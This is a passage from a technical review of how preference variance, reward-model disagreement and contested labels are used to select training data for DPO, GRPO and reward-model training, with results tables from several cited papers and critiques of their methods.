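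*Preference variance.* Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, use spread to choose prompts for DPO. They sample five responses to each prompt, convert the score differences into preference probabilities, and take the variance over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y,y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big]$$

Preference variance ranges from 0 to 0.25. Under model 1, it is 0.23 for the first two prompts in the table and 0 for the third.

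Guo and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem stating that a prompt's DPO update is small if its preference variance under the policy's implied reward is small. As stated, the theorem fails at the start of training, when the policy is identical to the reference model. Every implied reward is then 0, so the preference variance is also 0. The theorem therefore implies no update, but any fixed preference label produces one. A second theorem connects the update to the variance under an external reward model, but its error term includes twice the largest gap between the two rewards, which can easily be far larger than 0.25.

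The experiments are more convincing. Guo and colleagues trained separate policies on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. The table shows their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Policy and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
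| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The highest half also beat the random half on Arena-Hard in all four settings, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. In these runs, the same reward model chose the prompts and labelled the response it scored highest as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected. The method therefore favours prompts on which that reward model has a strong preference, whereas disagreement between reward models selects prompts on which the ensemble's preference is uncertain.

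In another experiment, a policy trained on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human, but UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. They also did not train on a random 10% for comparison. The full dataset may have been more than the policy needed, since its performance stopped improving about 64% of the way through training.

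*Visual training data.* Liang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *WeVisOne-VL*, use spread to choose training data for a model that locates objects in images. They sample a group of responses to each prompt and compute

$$U = 4m(1-m)s$$

where $m$ is the mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. If every reward is 0 or 1, $U$ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the responses succeed, and falls to 0.11 when 90% do. The factor $4m(1-m)$ further reduces the score of prompts that are very easy or very hard. The rule selected about 140,000 samples, to which Liang and colleagues added others for a total of 178,000. Their benchmark results cover the whole training recipe, so they do not show how much the selection rule contributed.

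Most of the rewards depend on how closely the predicted boxes overlap the correct ones, so a mixed group shows which attempts were better without requiring a choice between conflicting reward models.

*Content moderation.* Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) also had correct labels. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, they trained models at Meta to detect policy violations. They had Qwen3-8B answer each of 677 training examples six times. An example counted as easy if all six answers were correct, hard if all were wrong, and a disagreement if some were correct and some wrong. They trained with GRPO on different subsets. The table reports F1, which combines the share of violations the model finds with the share of flagged items that are violations.

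| Training examples | Number | F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Easy and split | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Split only | 61 | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 |

Training on the 61 split examples worked as well as training on all 677, while training on the easy examples worked clearly worse, as expected from how GRPO computes advantages. The paper also concludes that removing hard examples improves performance, but the F1 score was slightly lower without them.

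The reported counts don't add up: with 76 hard and 61 split examples, there should be 540 easy ones, not 566. A count of 540 would also match the 601 in the table (540 + 61). More importantly, the experiment doesn't include a run on 61 random examples. Liu and colleagues got strong results from only a few hundred examples in other experiments, so the smaller training set may work partly because the task needs little data. The experiment also covers only one model and one task, and the disagreement it uses is among the answers of the policy being trained, rather than among reward models judging those answers.

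### Contested labels in reward model training

Before these experiments, Wang and colleagues had looked for doubtful labels in preference data. They ranked pairs by the mean margin across the ten reward models from the running and address examples, not by how much the models disagreed. The mean was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means the models gave a higher average score to the response that the annotator had rejected. All ten models had trained on those labels, so a negative mean suggests that a label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data.

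The standard deviation of the margin was highest at both ends of this ranking. Selecting pairs by disagreement would therefore mix some of the most trustworthy labels with some that are probably wrong.

Wang and colleagues treated doubtful pairs in three ways when they trained new reward models:

- **Flipping** swaps the preferred and rejected responses in pairs whose mean margin suggests that the label is wrong.
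- **Label smoothing** treats a label as less than certain. If the target is a 90% preference instead of 100%, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln 9$, or 2.2, and the reward model has no reason to push the scores further apart.
- **An adaptive margin** subtracts the ensemble's mean margin $\hat\mu$ inside the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)-\hat\mu)$. If a new model scores both responses equally, the loss is 2.13 for a pair with a mean margin of 2 and 0.31 for a pair with a mean of −1. The new model therefore learns more from pairs on which the ensemble clearly supports the label.

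All three treatments limit the influence of labels the ensemble does not support. Flipping is the riskiest, because a mistake shared by the ten models would turn a correct label into a wrong one.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also found that reward models learned more from clear pairs. Training on the half of a preference dataset with the lowest loss led to faster learning and better accuracy on test comparisons than training on the half whose loss varied most. This measure of ambiguity uses the loss on each pair, not disagreement among several models. The measure may also favour pairs that resemble most of the test data, so the result does not show that unusual pairs are useless.

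### How much do contested pairs add?

*From Individual to Common* (Yin and Shi, 2026) provides the best evidence on what a policy learns from contested pairs without an oracle. Yin and Shi built a dataset, Donkey, from about 10,000 open-ended prompts, such as requests for creative writing, with two GPT-4o responses to each. Both responses were usually good, so the choice between them was close. Three other judges agreed with the reward model Skywork on 53%, 58% and 63% of the pairs. Yin and Shi found that agreement was typically 80% to 90% on datasets with larger differences in quality.

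They trained Gemma-2-2B on these pairs with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model. The judges were the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM, which agreed with each other on about 6,300 pairs.

| Training labels | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 0 | 37.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Random | 10,000 | 43.0% | 49.7% | 46.4% |
| Skywork | 10,000 | 48.2% | 64.6% | 56.4% |
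| ArmoRM | 10,000 | 49.3% | 60.0% | 54.7% |
| Skywork, smaller set | 6,000 | 47.2% | 57.1% | 52.1% |
| ArmoRM, smaller set | 6,000 | 49.8% | 54.1% | 52.0% |
| Agreed pairs only | 6,300 | 52.2% | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| Agreed pairs, reversed labels | 6,300 | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Agreed pairs, random labels on the rest | 10,000 | 51.2% | 58.0% | 54.6% |

Training on pairs where both judges agreed scored almost four points higher on average than training on about the same number of pairs labeled by either judge alone. Adding the roughly 3,700 contested pairs changed little. The average rose by 0.5 points with Skywork's labels and fell by 1.2 points with either ArmoRM's labels or random ones.

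Comparing the two full runs also tests whether the direction of a contested label matters. Apart from any ties, Skywork and ArmoRM gave the same label to every agreed pair and opposite labels to every contested pair, so the runs differed only in their contested labels. Reversing all of those labels changed the average by only 1.8 points, while reversing the agreed labels lowered it by 19.2 points. There were fewer contested pairs, but even per pair, reversing their labels had only about a sixth of the effect.

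The contested labels did affect the policy's style. On AlpacaEval, the policy trained on all of Skywork's labels produced answers 50% longer than the one trained on ArmoRM's, and the policy trained on agreed pairs fell in between. Length may also explain why adding Skywork's contested labels raised the Arena-Hard score by 5.1 points but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 4.0, since only the AlpacaEval score corrects for length here. Training on contested pairs may therefore teach the policy one reward model's preferences.

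Requiring more judges to agree lowered the AlpacaEval score. It fell from 52.2% to 50.8% with three judges, which left 4,000 pairs, and to 46.7% with four, which left 3,000. Yin and Shi attribute the decline to the loss of data. That is plausible, because training on the 3,000 pairs on which four judges agreed worked almost as well as training on 6,000 pairs labelled by Skywork alone.

Agreement with other judges was a poor guide to which single judge to use. A small Gemma model agreed with Skywork on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance, but training on its labels gave the highest AlpacaEval score, 54.8%. A judge can therefore disagree with the others on close pairs and still provide useful labels.

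The agreed pairs' lead also depends on which model evaluates the answers. Yin and Shi used Qwen2-72B as the main evaluator for AlpacaEval. With Llama-3.1-70B instead, training on all of Skywork's labels scored 52.8% and training on agreed pairs scored 51.4%. Yin and Shi don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

The results may not carry over to pairs where one response has a serious fault. Yin and Shi checked a sample of the responses by hand for factual errors, and most of the contested choices were probably matters of taste. In the bone marrow example from RaRE, by contrast, one judge gave a low rating because the answer broke a clear requirement. Reversing the label on a pair like that would train the policy to repeat the fault.
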